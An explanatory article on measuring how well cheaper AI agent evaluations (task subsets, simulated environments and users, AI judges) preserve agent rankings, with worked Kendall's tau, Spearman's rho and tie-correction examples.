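# Kendall's tau-b and Spearman's rho as measures of how well an evaluation preserves the ranking of AI agents

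## What does it mean for a cheaper evaluation to preserve a ranking of agents?

Kendall's tau-b and Spearman's rho are rank correlation coefficients. Each compares two orderings of the same items and gives a number between −1 and 1. The number is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite orders, and near 0 for unrelated ones. Researchers who evaluate AI agents use these coefficients to compare how the same agents rank under a cheap evaluation and an expensive one, and report the result as evidence that the cheap evaluation is an adequate substitute.

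An AI agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that lets it carry out a task over many steps. The agent uses tools to open files, run commands or fill in web forms, and then reacts to the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a model work on such tasks. The same model in two different scaffolds counts as two agents.

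A benchmark for agents is a fixed list of tasks, each with a check that decides whether the agent passed. The agent's score is its pass rate. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the results in a grid with a row for each agent and a column for each task. Each cell holds 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, or the share of successful attempts if the agent tried the task several times, so an agent's score is the average of its row. For example, on the public leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline*, which tests agents on airline customer service, an agent that combines the TAU-bench Tool Calling scaffold with OpenAI's o4-mini passed 28 of 50 tasks, a score of 56.00%, at a cost of $11.36.

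τ-bench takes its name from "tool-agent-user", not from Kendall's tau. Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, developed it in June 2024 and has since added τ²-bench (June 2025) and τ³-bench (March 2026). A score of 0.56 on τ-bench is a pass rate, whereas τ = 0.56 describes the agreement between two rankings. Some papers also use τ for other things, such as the record of a single agent run in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

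### Why agent evaluations are expensive

A conventional test of a language model grades one response to each prompt. An agent's attempt at a task, called a rollout, can run for dozens of steps. Each step calls the model at least once, usually with the record of earlier steps attached, and providers charge for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model reads or writes. Kapoor and colleagues report that a rollout often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens.

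Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is the best-known example of how much it costs to evaluate agents. Its 21,730 rollouts, covering 9 models on 9 benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. Even at that cost, Ndzomga points out, HAL used at most two scaffolds per benchmark and ran each combination of scaffold and model only once. Kapoor and colleagues also left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on everything else.

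More recent evaluations are also expensive. In June 2026 Shi and colleagues reported that a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs to repair, cost $715 to $935 for three leading models. A benchmark of similar size whose bugs involve images cost up to $2,270. A team tuning an agent pays this again after each change to the prompt or scaffold, and for every rival agent it compares. Repeating runs for reliability multiplies the cost further. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that a HAL-style evaluation with eight runs of everything costs roughly $320,000. In March 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also published results suggesting that evaluations with modest compute limits understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. If so, evaluators have to let agents run longer, which raises the cost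 again.

Question-and-answer tests can also be expensive. Hugging Face estimates that the original run of HELM, a 2022 suite that tested 30 models on 42 scenarios, cost about $100,000. But such suites contain thousands of short questions, many of them redundant, and researchers have cut the computation for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking. Agent benchmarks start with a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, so there is less to cut, and reductions have so far reached a factor of 2 to 3.5.

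Running fewer tasks is still the obvious way to save money. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, reasoning that a task almost every agent passes or fails gives little information about which agent is better. Shi and colleagues keep every task but stop a run as soon as a classifier, trained on other agents' runs, predicts with high confidence whether it will succeed or fail. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that HAL uses only part of the original task list for four of its nine benchmarks, including a "Mini" SWE-bench Verified with 50 of the 500 tasks. The "full" benchmark in a study of this kind may therefore already be a shortened one.

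### Getting the score right and getting the order right

Whether a cheaper evaluation is good enough depends on whether it has to estimate each agent's score on the full benchmark or only put the agents in the right order. An evaluation can do one of these well and the other badly. As an example, we can compare three invented agents on a full benchmark of 100 tasks and on three shortened versions of it.

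| Agent | Full benchmark (100 tasks) | Harder half (50 tasks) | Random half (50 tasks) | Random twenty (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 52% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 58% | 48% | 62% | 60% |
| C | 42% | 32% | 42% | 40% |

On the harder half, every score is ten points too low, so A's 52% is a poor estimate of its full score, but A still leads B and B leads C. The random half gives much better estimates, with no score off by more than four points, but it puts A and B in the wrong order. The twenty tasks give estimates within two points for all three agents but do not separate A from B.

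The harder half preserves the order well because its error is similar for all three agents. Hardy and colleagues make this point formally: a task that is equally difficult for every agent does not change their relative standing. A task that suits one agent better than another can change the order, so a short list that happens to contain several tasks that suit B can put B above A. An evaluator can estimate full-benchmark scores by fitting a regression to results on the short list, as Ndzomga does, but the plain average over the selected tasks is enough to rank the agents. In Ndzomga's data, the fitted scores became less accurate when agents used unfamiliar scaffolds, while the order held up much better.

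Ndzomga concludes that most practical uses, such as choosing a model or scaffold or filling a leaderboard, need only the order of the agents. This is clearly true for a leaderboard, but less clearly true for a company that will deploy an agent only if it completes nine tasks in ten, because the best agent in a weak group can still miss that threshold. A ranking also leaves out the distances between agents. In the full benchmark, A leads B by four points and B leads C by sixteen, but the ranking A, B, C doesn't show that the second gap is larger.

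It also matters whether the evaluation ranks complete agents, each a model plus a scaffold, or the underlying models. Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of agent benchmarks using a coefficient from 0 to 1, the share of relevant variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the ranked items. The coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete agents, but between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark, for models judged apart from any particular scaffold. A short benchmark that reproduces the order of complete agents may therefore be reproducing an order of models that would change under other scaffolds.

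### Pairs of agents

The reference ranking is the order of agents that researchers take as correct, usually their order by score on the full benchmark. The reduced ranking is the order of the same agents under the cheaper evaluation. Ranking fidelity is how closely the reduced ranking agrees with the reference ranking.

The natural unit is a pair of agents. For any two agents, each ranking puts one above the other or gives them equal scores, which leaves three possibilities:

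- A **concordant pair** is two agents that both rankings put in the same order. On the harder half of the invented benchmark all three pairs (A and B, A and C, B and C) are concordant.
- A **discordant pair**, or inversion, is two agents that the rankings put in opposite orders, like A and B on the random half.
- A **tied pair** is two agents with equal scores in at least one of the rankings, like A and B on the random twenty.

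Ties are common when the task list is short, because few distinct scores are possible. An agent that attempts 20 tasks once each can only get one of 21 pass rates.

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs, because each agent can be paired with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Three agents form 3 pairs, 9 agents form 36, and the 101 agents that Ndzomga took from the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, form 5,050. If there are no ties, the number of discordant pairs ranges from 0, when the two orders match, to n(n − 1)/2, when one is the reverse of the other. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) use this count as their measure of error. They call it Kendall-tau distance and divide it by n(n − 1)/2 so that groups of different sizes can be compared. A single misplaced agent can create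 many discordant pairs. If the best of nine agents drops to last place while the rest keep their order, 8 of the 36 pairs are discordant.

In part of their work, Lanctot and colleagues generated artificial agents from a known order, so they could compare every estimate with the true order. Evaluators of real agents can't do this. Their reference ranking is itself a measurement, made with a finite number of tasks and often a single run, and they treat it as correct because it is the best they have.

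### Simulators and AI judges in place of the real thing

Pairs are counted the same way whenever something inexpensive replaces something expensive, whether the replacement is a shorter list of tasks or, as was often the case in 2026, another AI model.

*OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests agents on professional work that has no public test environment, such as hospital triage and customs processing. A language model simulates the environment by inventing a reply to each of the agent's tool calls. The paper compares eight agents under three simulators. With the default simulator, a Gemini model that was also used to build and check the tasks, the agents passed 67.9% of tasks on average. With GPT-5.2 as the simulator, the average fell to 29.3%, partly because GPT-5.2 made up hospital rooms and left people off staff lists. The GPT-5.2 scores are useless as estimates of the default scores,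 but they preserve the order of the agents better. Taking the default order as the reference, 21 of the 28 pairs are concordant, 6 are discordant, and one is tied because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus both score 28.3%. That is better than the 14 or so concordant pairs a random order would produce, but it is a poor result for a ranking anyone wants to rely on. The discordant pairs include Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7, even though Kimi led by ten points under the default simulator. A third simulator, Qwen 3.5 Plus, did not invent rooms or omit staff as GPT-5.2 did, and it kept 24 of the 28 pairs in order.

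Other researchers simulate the people an agent works for. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, replayed real working sessions with a language model as the user, ranked the agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed, and compared the result with a reference ranking based on real users' reactions. This comparison detected a fault that four existing sets of quality measures missed, in which a simulated user had been told to be lenient with one agent. But the same AI judge labelled the real and simulated users' reactions, so a mistake it made on both could look like agreement. In robotics, *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a learned simulator that replaces trials with physical robots, and checks its ranking of eight control programs against a real-world leaderboard.

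An AI judge can also replace human graders. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI models vote on 4,000 comparisons between the answers of nine chat systems, each of which already had a human vote. Chat systems are simpler than agents, but the question is the same, and the result depended heavily on the judge. Of the 36 pairs of systems, the two best judges each inverted 2 relative to the human ranking, two others each inverted 6, and the worst inverted 15, close to the 18 expected from a random order.

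Replacing a judge also raises the question of what the reference should be, which hardly comes up when the cheaper evaluation is just a shorter version of the expensive one. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) examined a common shortcut for evaluating customer-service agents, in which simulated customers talk to each agent and an AI judge scores the conversations. People usually validate such judges against human ratings, but *GAUGE* ranked its 25 agents by whether they had completed the customer's task, mostly checked by inspecting the database afterwards. Human raters also judged how satisfactory each conversation was in a sample of 150. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfactory and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so satisfaction was practically unrelated to success. A judge that imitated those raters perfectly could therefore preserve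 a ranking by satisfaction and still be a poor guide to which agents complete customers' tasks.

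## How are Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho calculated?

Both coefficients use only the two rankings, not the scores behind them. Kendall's tau depends on how many pairs of agents are concordant and discordant. Spearman's rho depends on how many places each agent moves between the two rankings. The formulas are simplest when no two agents have equal scores, as in the example that follows, because ties require a correction.

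Charles Spearman published rho, the older of the two coefficients, in 1904. He applied Pearson's correlation, the standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line, to ranks instead of raw measurements, so that a few extreme values would matter less (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*). His formula for ranks differed slightly from the modern one, according to StatsRef's *Rank correlation*.

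Maurice Kendall proposed tau in *A new measure of rank correlation* (1938) as a coefficient that is easy to calculate and has a natural interpretation. According to *Kendall tau metric* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Gustav Fechner and others had discussed the same quantity around 1900, and Kendall rediscovered it independently.

Papers on agent evaluation often report both tau and rho. Ndzomga gives rho for comparison with earlier work and tau because it is easier to interpret. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also report both in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, where they test how well a small share of a benchmark's tasks predicts the ranking of coding agents on the full benchmark.

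### An example with eight agents

Suppose that eight invented agents, P to W, take a full benchmark and two different shortened versions of it, with these results:

| Agent | Reference rank | Reduced rank, case 1 | Reduced rank, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| U | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| V | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| W | 8 | 7 | 8 |

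In case 1, three pairs of neighbouring agents swap ranks: P and Q, S and T, and V and W. In case 2, the best agent, P, falls to fourth, which moves Q, R and S up one place each. The bottom four agents keep their ranks.

### Kendall's tau

Let C be the number of concordant pairs and D the number of discordant pairs. Tau is the difference between them, divided by the total number of pairs:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

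Eight agents form 28 pairs. Each pair has two rank differences, one from each ranking, found by subtracting one agent's rank from the other's. The pair is concordant if the product of these differences is positive and discordant if it is negative. For P and Q in case 1, the differences are 1 − 2 = −1 and 2 − 1 = 1, so the product is −1 and the pair is discordant.

A quicker way to find D by hand is to write the reduced ranks in the order of the reference ranking, count how many smaller numbers come after each one, and add up the counts.

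In case 1 the list is 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6, 8, 7. The 2 has one smaller number after it (the 1), the 5 has one (the 4), and the 8 has one (the 7). So D = 3, C = 28 − 3 = 25, and

τ = (25 − 3)/28 = 22/28 = 0.786

In case 2 the list is 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8. Only the 4 has smaller numbers after it, and there are three of them, so P is in the wrong order with each of Q, R and S. D is again 3, and tau is again 0.786.

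Without ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so C is the total number of pairs minus D. Substituting this into the formula leaves a version that needs only the discordant pairs:

τ = 1 − 4D/(n(n − 1))

For both cases this gives 1 − 12/56 = 0.786. Tau is coarse in a small group because each pair counts for a lot. With eight agents and no ties, each extra discordant pair lowers tau by 4/56, or about 0.071. Two discordant pairs give 0.857 and three give 0.786, so tau can never be exactly 0.80.

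Tau is also the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs. Here that is 89.3% − 10.7% = 78.6%, or 0.786. So in this example, a tau of 0.786 means that 89.3% of the pairs are in the right order, not 78.6%.

### Spearman's rho

Rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If x is an agent's reference rank, y its reduced rank, and x̄ and ȳ the average ranks, then

ρ = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

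where Σ means the sum over all agents. An agent that is above average in both rankings, or below average in both, adds a positive product to the top line. An agent that is above average in one and below average in the other adds a negative one.

The ranks 1 to 8 average 4.5. In case 1, P has ranks 1 and 2, which are 3.5 and 2.5 below the average, so P contributes (−3.5)(−2.5) = 8.75. S has ranks 4 and 5, one below the average and one above, so S contributes (−0.5)(0.5) = −0.25. The eight products add up to 39.

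Both rankings contain the ranks 1 to 8, whose squared distances from their mean of 4.5 add up to 42. The denominator is therefore √(42 × 42) = 42, and rho is 39/42 = 0.929.

Most textbooks give a shorter formula, which uses the difference d = x − y between an agent's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

The two formulas agree whenever there are no ties. The ranks 1 to n always have squared distances from their average that add up to n(n² − 1)/12, which is 42 for n = 8. The average rank is also the same in both rankings, so d equals (x − x̄) − (y − ȳ). Squaring this and adding over all agents gives

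Σd² = 2 · n(n² − 1)/12 − 2Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ)

The last sum is the top line of the Pearson formula. Solving for it and dividing by n(n² − 1)/12 produces the short version.

| Agent | d, case 1 | d², case 1 | d, case 2 | d², case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | 1 | −3 | 9 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| U | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
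| W | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | **6** | 0 | **12** |

With n = 8, n(n² − 1) is 8 × 63 = 504. The results are:

- Case 1: ρ = 1 − (6 × 6)/504 = 0.929
- Case 2: ρ = 1 − (6 × 12)/504 = 0.857

The two reduced rankings have the same tau, and their rhos differ only because rho squares the differences in rank. The agents move six places in total in both rankings, but P's single move of three places adds 9 to the sum of squares, whereas three moves of one place would add only 3.

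In 1906, Spearman also proposed the footrule, a coefficient without the squares. *Spearman rho metric* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives its formula as 1 − 3Σ|d|/(n² − 1), where |d| is the number of places an agent moves in either direction. The footrule is 1 − 18/63 = 0.714 in both cases. Evaluators of agents rarely use it, but it is useful for checking where a difference in rho comes from.

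### What 1, 0 and −1 mean

If the reduced ranking matches the reference ranking exactly, D and Σd² are both 0 and both coefficients equal 1. If it is the exact reverse, all 28 pairs are discordant and tau is −28/28 = −1. P moves seven places, Q five, R three and S one, and the bottom four agents move by the same amounts in the other direction. The squared moves add up to 168, so rho is 1 − (6 × 168)/504 = −1.

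A tau of 0 means that there are as many concordant pairs as discordant ones. For eight agents, that means 14 of the 28 pairs are still in the right order. Tossing a coin for each pair would do as well on average. A negative tau is worse than chance, and would suggest that the cheap evaluation favours agents that do badly on the full one. Rho is 0 when Σd² is half its maximum, which is 84 for eight agents.

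Random rankings average 0 on both coefficients, but a single random ranking can land well away from it, particularly in a small group. Abdi (2007), in *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*, lists all 24 possible orders of four items and compares each with the order 1, 2, 3, 4:

| Tau | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

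The tau values for the 24 possible orders of four agents are symmetric around 0, but four of them are 2/3 or higher. A reduced ranking that contained no information would therefore reach at least 2/3 about one time in six.

Rho can take more values than tau for the same number of agents. For five agents, StatsRef counts 21 possible values of rho, while tau has 11. For eight agents, the numbers are 85 and 29. This is why rho can change while tau stays the same, as it does between cases 1 and 2.

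Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho depend only on the order of the scores, whereas a Pearson correlation of the raw scores usually changes when the scores change but their order does not. A tau or rho of 1 is therefore not evidence that a shortened benchmark estimates the scores well.

### Kendall tau distance

Some papers report the Kendall tau distance, the count of discordant pairs, instead of tau. In both cases above the distance is 3, or 3/28 = 0.107 when normalised. Tau is 1 minus twice the normalised distance, which here gives 1 − 2 × 0.107 = 0.786. The two measures contain the same information, but a larger distance means a smaller tau.

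The distance is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. In case 1, each of the three misplaced pairs needs one swap. In case 2, P has to move past S, R and Q, which also takes three swaps. Van Doorn, Westfall and Lee (2021) observe in *Using the weighted Kendall Distance to analyze rank data in psychology* that computer scientists tend to work with the distance, while psychologists mostly use rank correlations to test whether two variables are related.

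The distance is convenient for further calculations with rankings. Lanctot and colleagues generated artificial agents with a known true order and needed a noisy ranking of them for each task. They drew these rankings from the Mallows model, in which each discordant pair multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant factor below 1. If the factor is 0.5, a ranking with three discordant pairs is one eighth as likely as the true order. Cases 1 and 2 would be equally likely under this model because they have the same number of discordant pairs.

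Another use is to merge several rankings into one. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) describes the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the ranking with the smallest total distance to all the original rankings. Computing this ranking exactly can take too long when there are many items, so people often use approximations.

The Kendall tau distance counts every discordant pair equally, so it is a poor guide for an evaluator who only cares about the best few agents. Lanctot and colleagues therefore combine two errors, the share of the true top k agents missing from the estimated top k and the normalised distance among the true top k agents. The first error gets more weight as k gets smaller. For the top three of eight agents, the weights are 5/7 and 2/7.

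In case 1, the reduced ranking has the right three agents at the top (P, Q and R) but puts one of their three pairs in the wrong order, so the combined error is 2/7 × 1/3 = 0.095. In case 2, the reduced ranking leaves P out of the top three and puts two of the three pairs in the wrong order, so the combined error is 5/7 × 1/3 + 2/7 × 2/3 = 0.429. This is more than four times as large, although the ordinary distance is 3 in both cases.

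Notation varies enough to cause mistakes. Van Doorn and colleagues write τ for the distance, so a "τ" of 3 in their paper is a number of swaps, not a correlation. Abdi counts each inverted pair twice, once for each ranking it appears in, so the formula is 1 − 2d/(n(n − 1)), where d is the doubled count. Putting the ordinary distance of 3 into that formula gives 0.893 for the eight agents instead of 0.786.

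## What happens when agents tie?

The calculations for agents P to W assumed that no two agents had the same score, which is unrealistic for a short benchmark. Since 20 pass/fail tasks allow only 21 scores, any group of 22 agents must contain a tie. If Ndzomga's 101 Terminal-Bench agents were scored on those 20 tasks, at least 194 of their 5,050 pairs would tie, even if the scores were spread as evenly as possible.

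Real agents' scores cluster, so the actual count would be higher. If two agents each have an even chance of passing any task, independently of each other, they tie about 18% of the time on 10 tasks, 13% on 20 and 8% on 50. Ties are more common near the ends of the scale. Two agents that each have a 90% chance of passing any task tie about 21% of the time on 20 tasks. Agents also tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which makes ties even more likely. As agents improve on a fixed benchmark, ties therefore become more common among the best ones, which are usually the agents people most want to tell apart. Running each task three times helps, because an agent can then have any of 61 scores on 20 tasks, but it triples the cost.

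### Six agents and four tied pairs

Suppose six new invented agents take a full benchmark of 50 tasks and a subset of 10:

| Agent | Full benchmark (passes out of 50) | Subset (passes out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8 |
| B | 36 | 8 |
| C | 36 | 7 |
| D | 30 | 6 |
| E | 22 | 6 |
| F | 15 | 7 |

Six agents form 15 pairs. Agents B and C tie on the full benchmark. On the subset, A ties with B, C with F, and D with E. Both rankings separate the other 11 pairs, and nine of those are concordant. The two discordant pairs both involve F, which comes last on the full benchmark but beats D and E on the subset.

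In the formulas, C and D are still the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, not agents C and D. Here C = 9, D = 2 and C − D = 7.

### One numerator, four denominators

Statisticians agree on the numerator, C − D, but have proposed several numbers to divide it by.

Tau-a is the tau of the previous section, with no correction for ties. It divides by all pairs, including tied pairs, which add nothing to the numerator. Gamma, which Leo Goodman and William Kruskal introduced in 1954, divides only by the pairs that neither ranking ties. Somers' D, by the sociologist Robert Somers, divides by the pairs that one chosen ranking separates, even if the other ties them. Tau-b multiplies the number of pairs that one ranking separates by the number that the other separates, and divides by the square root of the product.

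Let n₀ be the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Let T₁ be the number of pairs tied in the reference ranking and T₂ the number tied in the reduced ranking, with a pair tied in both counting in each. Then

tau-a = (C − D)/n₀

Somers' D, over the pairs the reference separates = (C − D)/(n₀ − T₁)

tau-b = (C − D)/√((n₀ − T₁)(n₀ − T₂))

gamma = (C − D)/(C + D)

In the example T₁ is 1 and T₂ is 3, which gives these values:

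| Coefficient | Denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 15 | 7/15 = 0.467 |
| Somers' D, pairs the reference separates | 14 | 7/14 = 0.500 |
| Tau-b | √(14 × 12) = 12.96 | 0.540 |
| Somers' D, pairs the subset separates | 12 | 7/12 = 0.583 |
| Gamma | 11 | 7/11 = 0.636 |

The same two columns of scores give coefficients from 0.467 to 0.636, depending on the denominator. In absolute value, tau-b always lies between tau-a and gamma. Neither ranking can separate more than n₀ pairs, so the square root in tau-b is never larger than n₀. Each ranking separates at least the C + D pairs that both separate, so the square root is never smaller than C + D. If there are no ties, all the denominators equal n₀ and the coefficients are identical.

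Tau-b also lies between the two Somers' Ds, because it is their geometric mean:

√(7/14 × 7/12) = 7/√(14 × 12) = 0.540

In general, tau-b is the geometric mean of the absolute values of the two Somers' Ds, with their common sign restored (Newson 2006, *probability and z-statistic*). The two Ds always have the same sign because they share the numerator C − D, and the sign has to be restored because the product of two negative Ds is positive. Newson prefers tau-a and Somers' D to tau-b because those two translate directly into probabilities.

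*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) restates the form that Kendall gave the coefficient in 1945, which makes the square root easier to understand. Each ranking becomes a list with one entry per pair of agents, whose value is 1 if the first agent is ahead, −1 if it is behind, and 0 if the two are tied. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives C − D, which is 7. Doing the same with a list and itself gives the number of pairs that the ranking separates, which is 14 for the reference and 12 for the subset. Tau-b divides the first sum by the product of the square roots of the other two. This is the formula for cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Each Somers' D is the slope of a regression line that predicts one list from the other, and the square of tau-b is the product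 of these two slopes, just as the square of Pearson's correlation is the product of the two slopes in ordinary regression.

### Accuracy or agreement?

Kendall (1945), in *The treatment of ties in ranking problems*, compared two existing ways of handling ties, one by Max Woodbury and one by "Student" (William Gosset). Urbano and Marrero (2017) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* that Kendall matched them to different situations. Woodbury's version, now called tau-a, measures how accurately an observer recovers a true order that has no ties. An observer who ties two items has failed to separate items that really differ, so the pair stays in the denominator. Student's version, now called tau-b, measures agreement between two observers when neither is an authority. For each observer, the denominator counts only the pairs that observer separated. Kendall first labelled the coefficients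 W and S, and changed the letters to a and b in a later book.

Testing a smaller evaluation is closer to the accuracy case, because researchers take the reference ranking as correct. Agents D and E are eight tasks apart on the full benchmark, so a subset that cannot separate them has lost information. Tau-a would fit if the reference had no ties. The reference in the example has one, so Somers' D fits better when computed only over the pairs that the reference separates. It leaves out the tied pair, where there is no difference for the subset to reproduce. The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Somers' D* likewise subtracts pairs tied on the independent variable from the denominator. In an agent evaluation, the reference ranking is the independent variable.

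The choice matters most when the reduced ranking is very coarse. Suppose a different subset gives agents A to E 7 passes each and F 6. This subset identifies the worst agent correctly and shows nothing else. It has five concordant pairs and no discordant ones, so the coefficients are:

| Coefficient | Original subset | Subset that only singles out F |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.467 | 0.333 |
| Somers' D, pairs the reference separates | 0.500 | 0.357 |
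| Tau-b | 0.540 | 0.598 |
| Gamma | 0.636 | 1.000 |

The coarse subset gets a perfect gamma. Its tau-b is higher than that of the original, which put nine pairs in the right order and two in the wrong order, but its tau-a and Somers' D are lower. An evaluator might prefer the coarse subset because it puts no pair in the wrong order, but it would be a poor basis for a leaderboard. Gamma in particular is hard to defend as a measure of ranking fidelity, since a cheap evaluation can raise it by leaving agents tied.

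Tau-b has the opposite problem when an evaluation is good but short. It reaches 1 only if the two rankings tie exactly the same pairs. If the reference has no ties and the reduced ranking ties one pair in eight, tau-b cannot exceed √(7/8) = 0.935, even if every other pair is in the right order. Ties can also keep tau-b from reaching −1. Katerenchuk and Rosenberg (2018), in *RankDCG*, reversed a list of ten items with the scores 9, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and got a tau of −0.8. They count this as a fault of tau, since the worst possible ranking should get the lowest possible score. It happens because the ties fall in different places in the two lists. Each list separates 35 of the 45 pairs, but only 28 pairs are separate in both, and −28/35 is −0.8.

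No single coefficient shows how much of a result comes from ties. If a paper reports the number of concordant pairs, discordant pairs and ties in each ranking, readers can calculate whichever coefficient they need. Few papers report these counts, although they fit on one line.

### Breaking ties by hand

An evaluator could avoid the whole problem by putting tied agents in some arbitrary order. This makes the result arbitrary as well. The six agents have one tied pair in the reference and three in the subset, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to break all the ties. Each broken tie adds one concordant or one discordant pair. The results are:

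| Tau after breaking all four ties | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.600 | 0.733 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ways | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The average of the 16 values is 0.467, which is tau-a. Tau-a can therefore also be interpreted as the expected tau if the ties were broken at random. Urbano and Marrero credit Woodbury with noticing this relationship.

People rarely break ties at random. If an evaluator sorts tied agents alphabetically, A goes ahead of B, C ahead of F and D ahead of E on the subset, and B ahead of C on the full benchmark. All four choices add a concordant pair because the agents' names follow the reference order, so tau is 0.733, the highest of the 16 values. Code can produce the same effect by accident. Many sorting functions leave tied items in their original order, so a script that lists the agents from best to worst on the full benchmark and then sorts them by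 subset score breaks every tie in the subset in the reference order.

Vigna warns against breaking ties arbitrarily. In a snapshot of English Wikipedia with about four million pages, 99.95% of pages had the same number of incoming links as some other page, and more than half a million had exactly one. A ranking of these pages by incoming links would depend heavily on how the software broke the ties.

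### Spearman's rho and midranks

For rho, each tied agent gets the average of the places the tied group occupies, called the midrank. Agents B and C occupy places 2 and 3 on the full benchmark, so each gets 2.5. On the subset, A and B occupy places 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5. C and F occupy 3 and 4 and get 3.5 each, and D and E occupy 5 and 6 and get 5.5 each.

| Agent | Reference midrank | Subset midrank | d | d² |
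|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| E | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| F | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Sum | | | 0 | **11** |

Rho is still the Pearson correlation of these ranks. The average rank is 3.5 in both columns. The products of the distances from 3.5 add up to 11 (the match with the sum of d² is a coincidence), and the squared distances add up to 17 for the reference and 16 for the subset. So

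ρ = 11/√(17 × 16) = 0.667

The textbook shortcut gives a different answer:

1 − (6 × 11)/(6 × 35) = 0.686

The shortcut is wrong here because it assumes that the squared distances from the average rank add up to n(n² − 1)/12 in each ranking, which is 17.5 for six agents. Each group of t tied agents reduces that sum by (t³ − t)/12, or 0.5 for a tied pair. The reference ranking has one tied pair, so its sum is 17, and the subset ranking has three, so its sum is 16.

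An error of 0.02 is small, but the shortcut gets worse as ties accumulate. If the reference has no ties and all the agents tie on the subset, every agent has the same midrank on the subset, and Σd² is n(n² − 1)/12. The shortcut then gives 1 − 6/12 = 0.5 for any number of agents, which is a moderate correlation for a subset that contains no information about the ranking.

Another mistake is to compute rho from the ranks on a published leaderboard. Many leaderboards use sports-style places, in which two agents tied for second both get 2 and the next agent gets 4. For the six agents, the Pearson correlation of these places is 0.682, while the correct rho is 0.667. Tau is unaffected because it depends only on which agent in each pair is ahead. The simplest way to avoid the error is to give the software the raw scores and let it assign the midranks.

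### When every agent ties

All the agents can tie if a subset is very small, or if its tasks are so easy that every agent passes them all or so hard that every agent fails them all. C and D are then both 0, so tau-a is 0/15 = 0, and Somers' D over the pairs that the reference separates is 0/14 = 0. Tau-b, gamma and rho are undefined because they all require dividing zero by zero.

Urbano and Marrero use the two situations above to explain the difference. An observer who ties everything is no better than chance at recovering a true order, so an accuracy of 0 makes sense. But there is no agreement to measure, because the observer has not ordered any two items.

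Software returns a missing value in this situation. Katerenchuk and Rosenberg predicted the standing of Reddit users from their comments, and their weakest method gave every user the same rank. They report its Kendall's tau as "nan" (not a number). The same method got respectable-looking scores of 0.79 for average precision and 0.883 for nDCG, two measures from search-engine research, although it had not ranked anyone.

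An undefined value is easy to miss when researchers average many values, for instance over repeated random subsets. Suppose that four subsets have a tau-b of 0.80 and the agents all tie on a fifth, so its tau-b is undefined. Leaving out the fifth gives an average of 0.80, and counting it as 0 gives 0.64. If the subset caused the tie, leaving it out hides a failure, and 0 is the fairer value. An averaging function that skips missing values will leave out such cases without warning.

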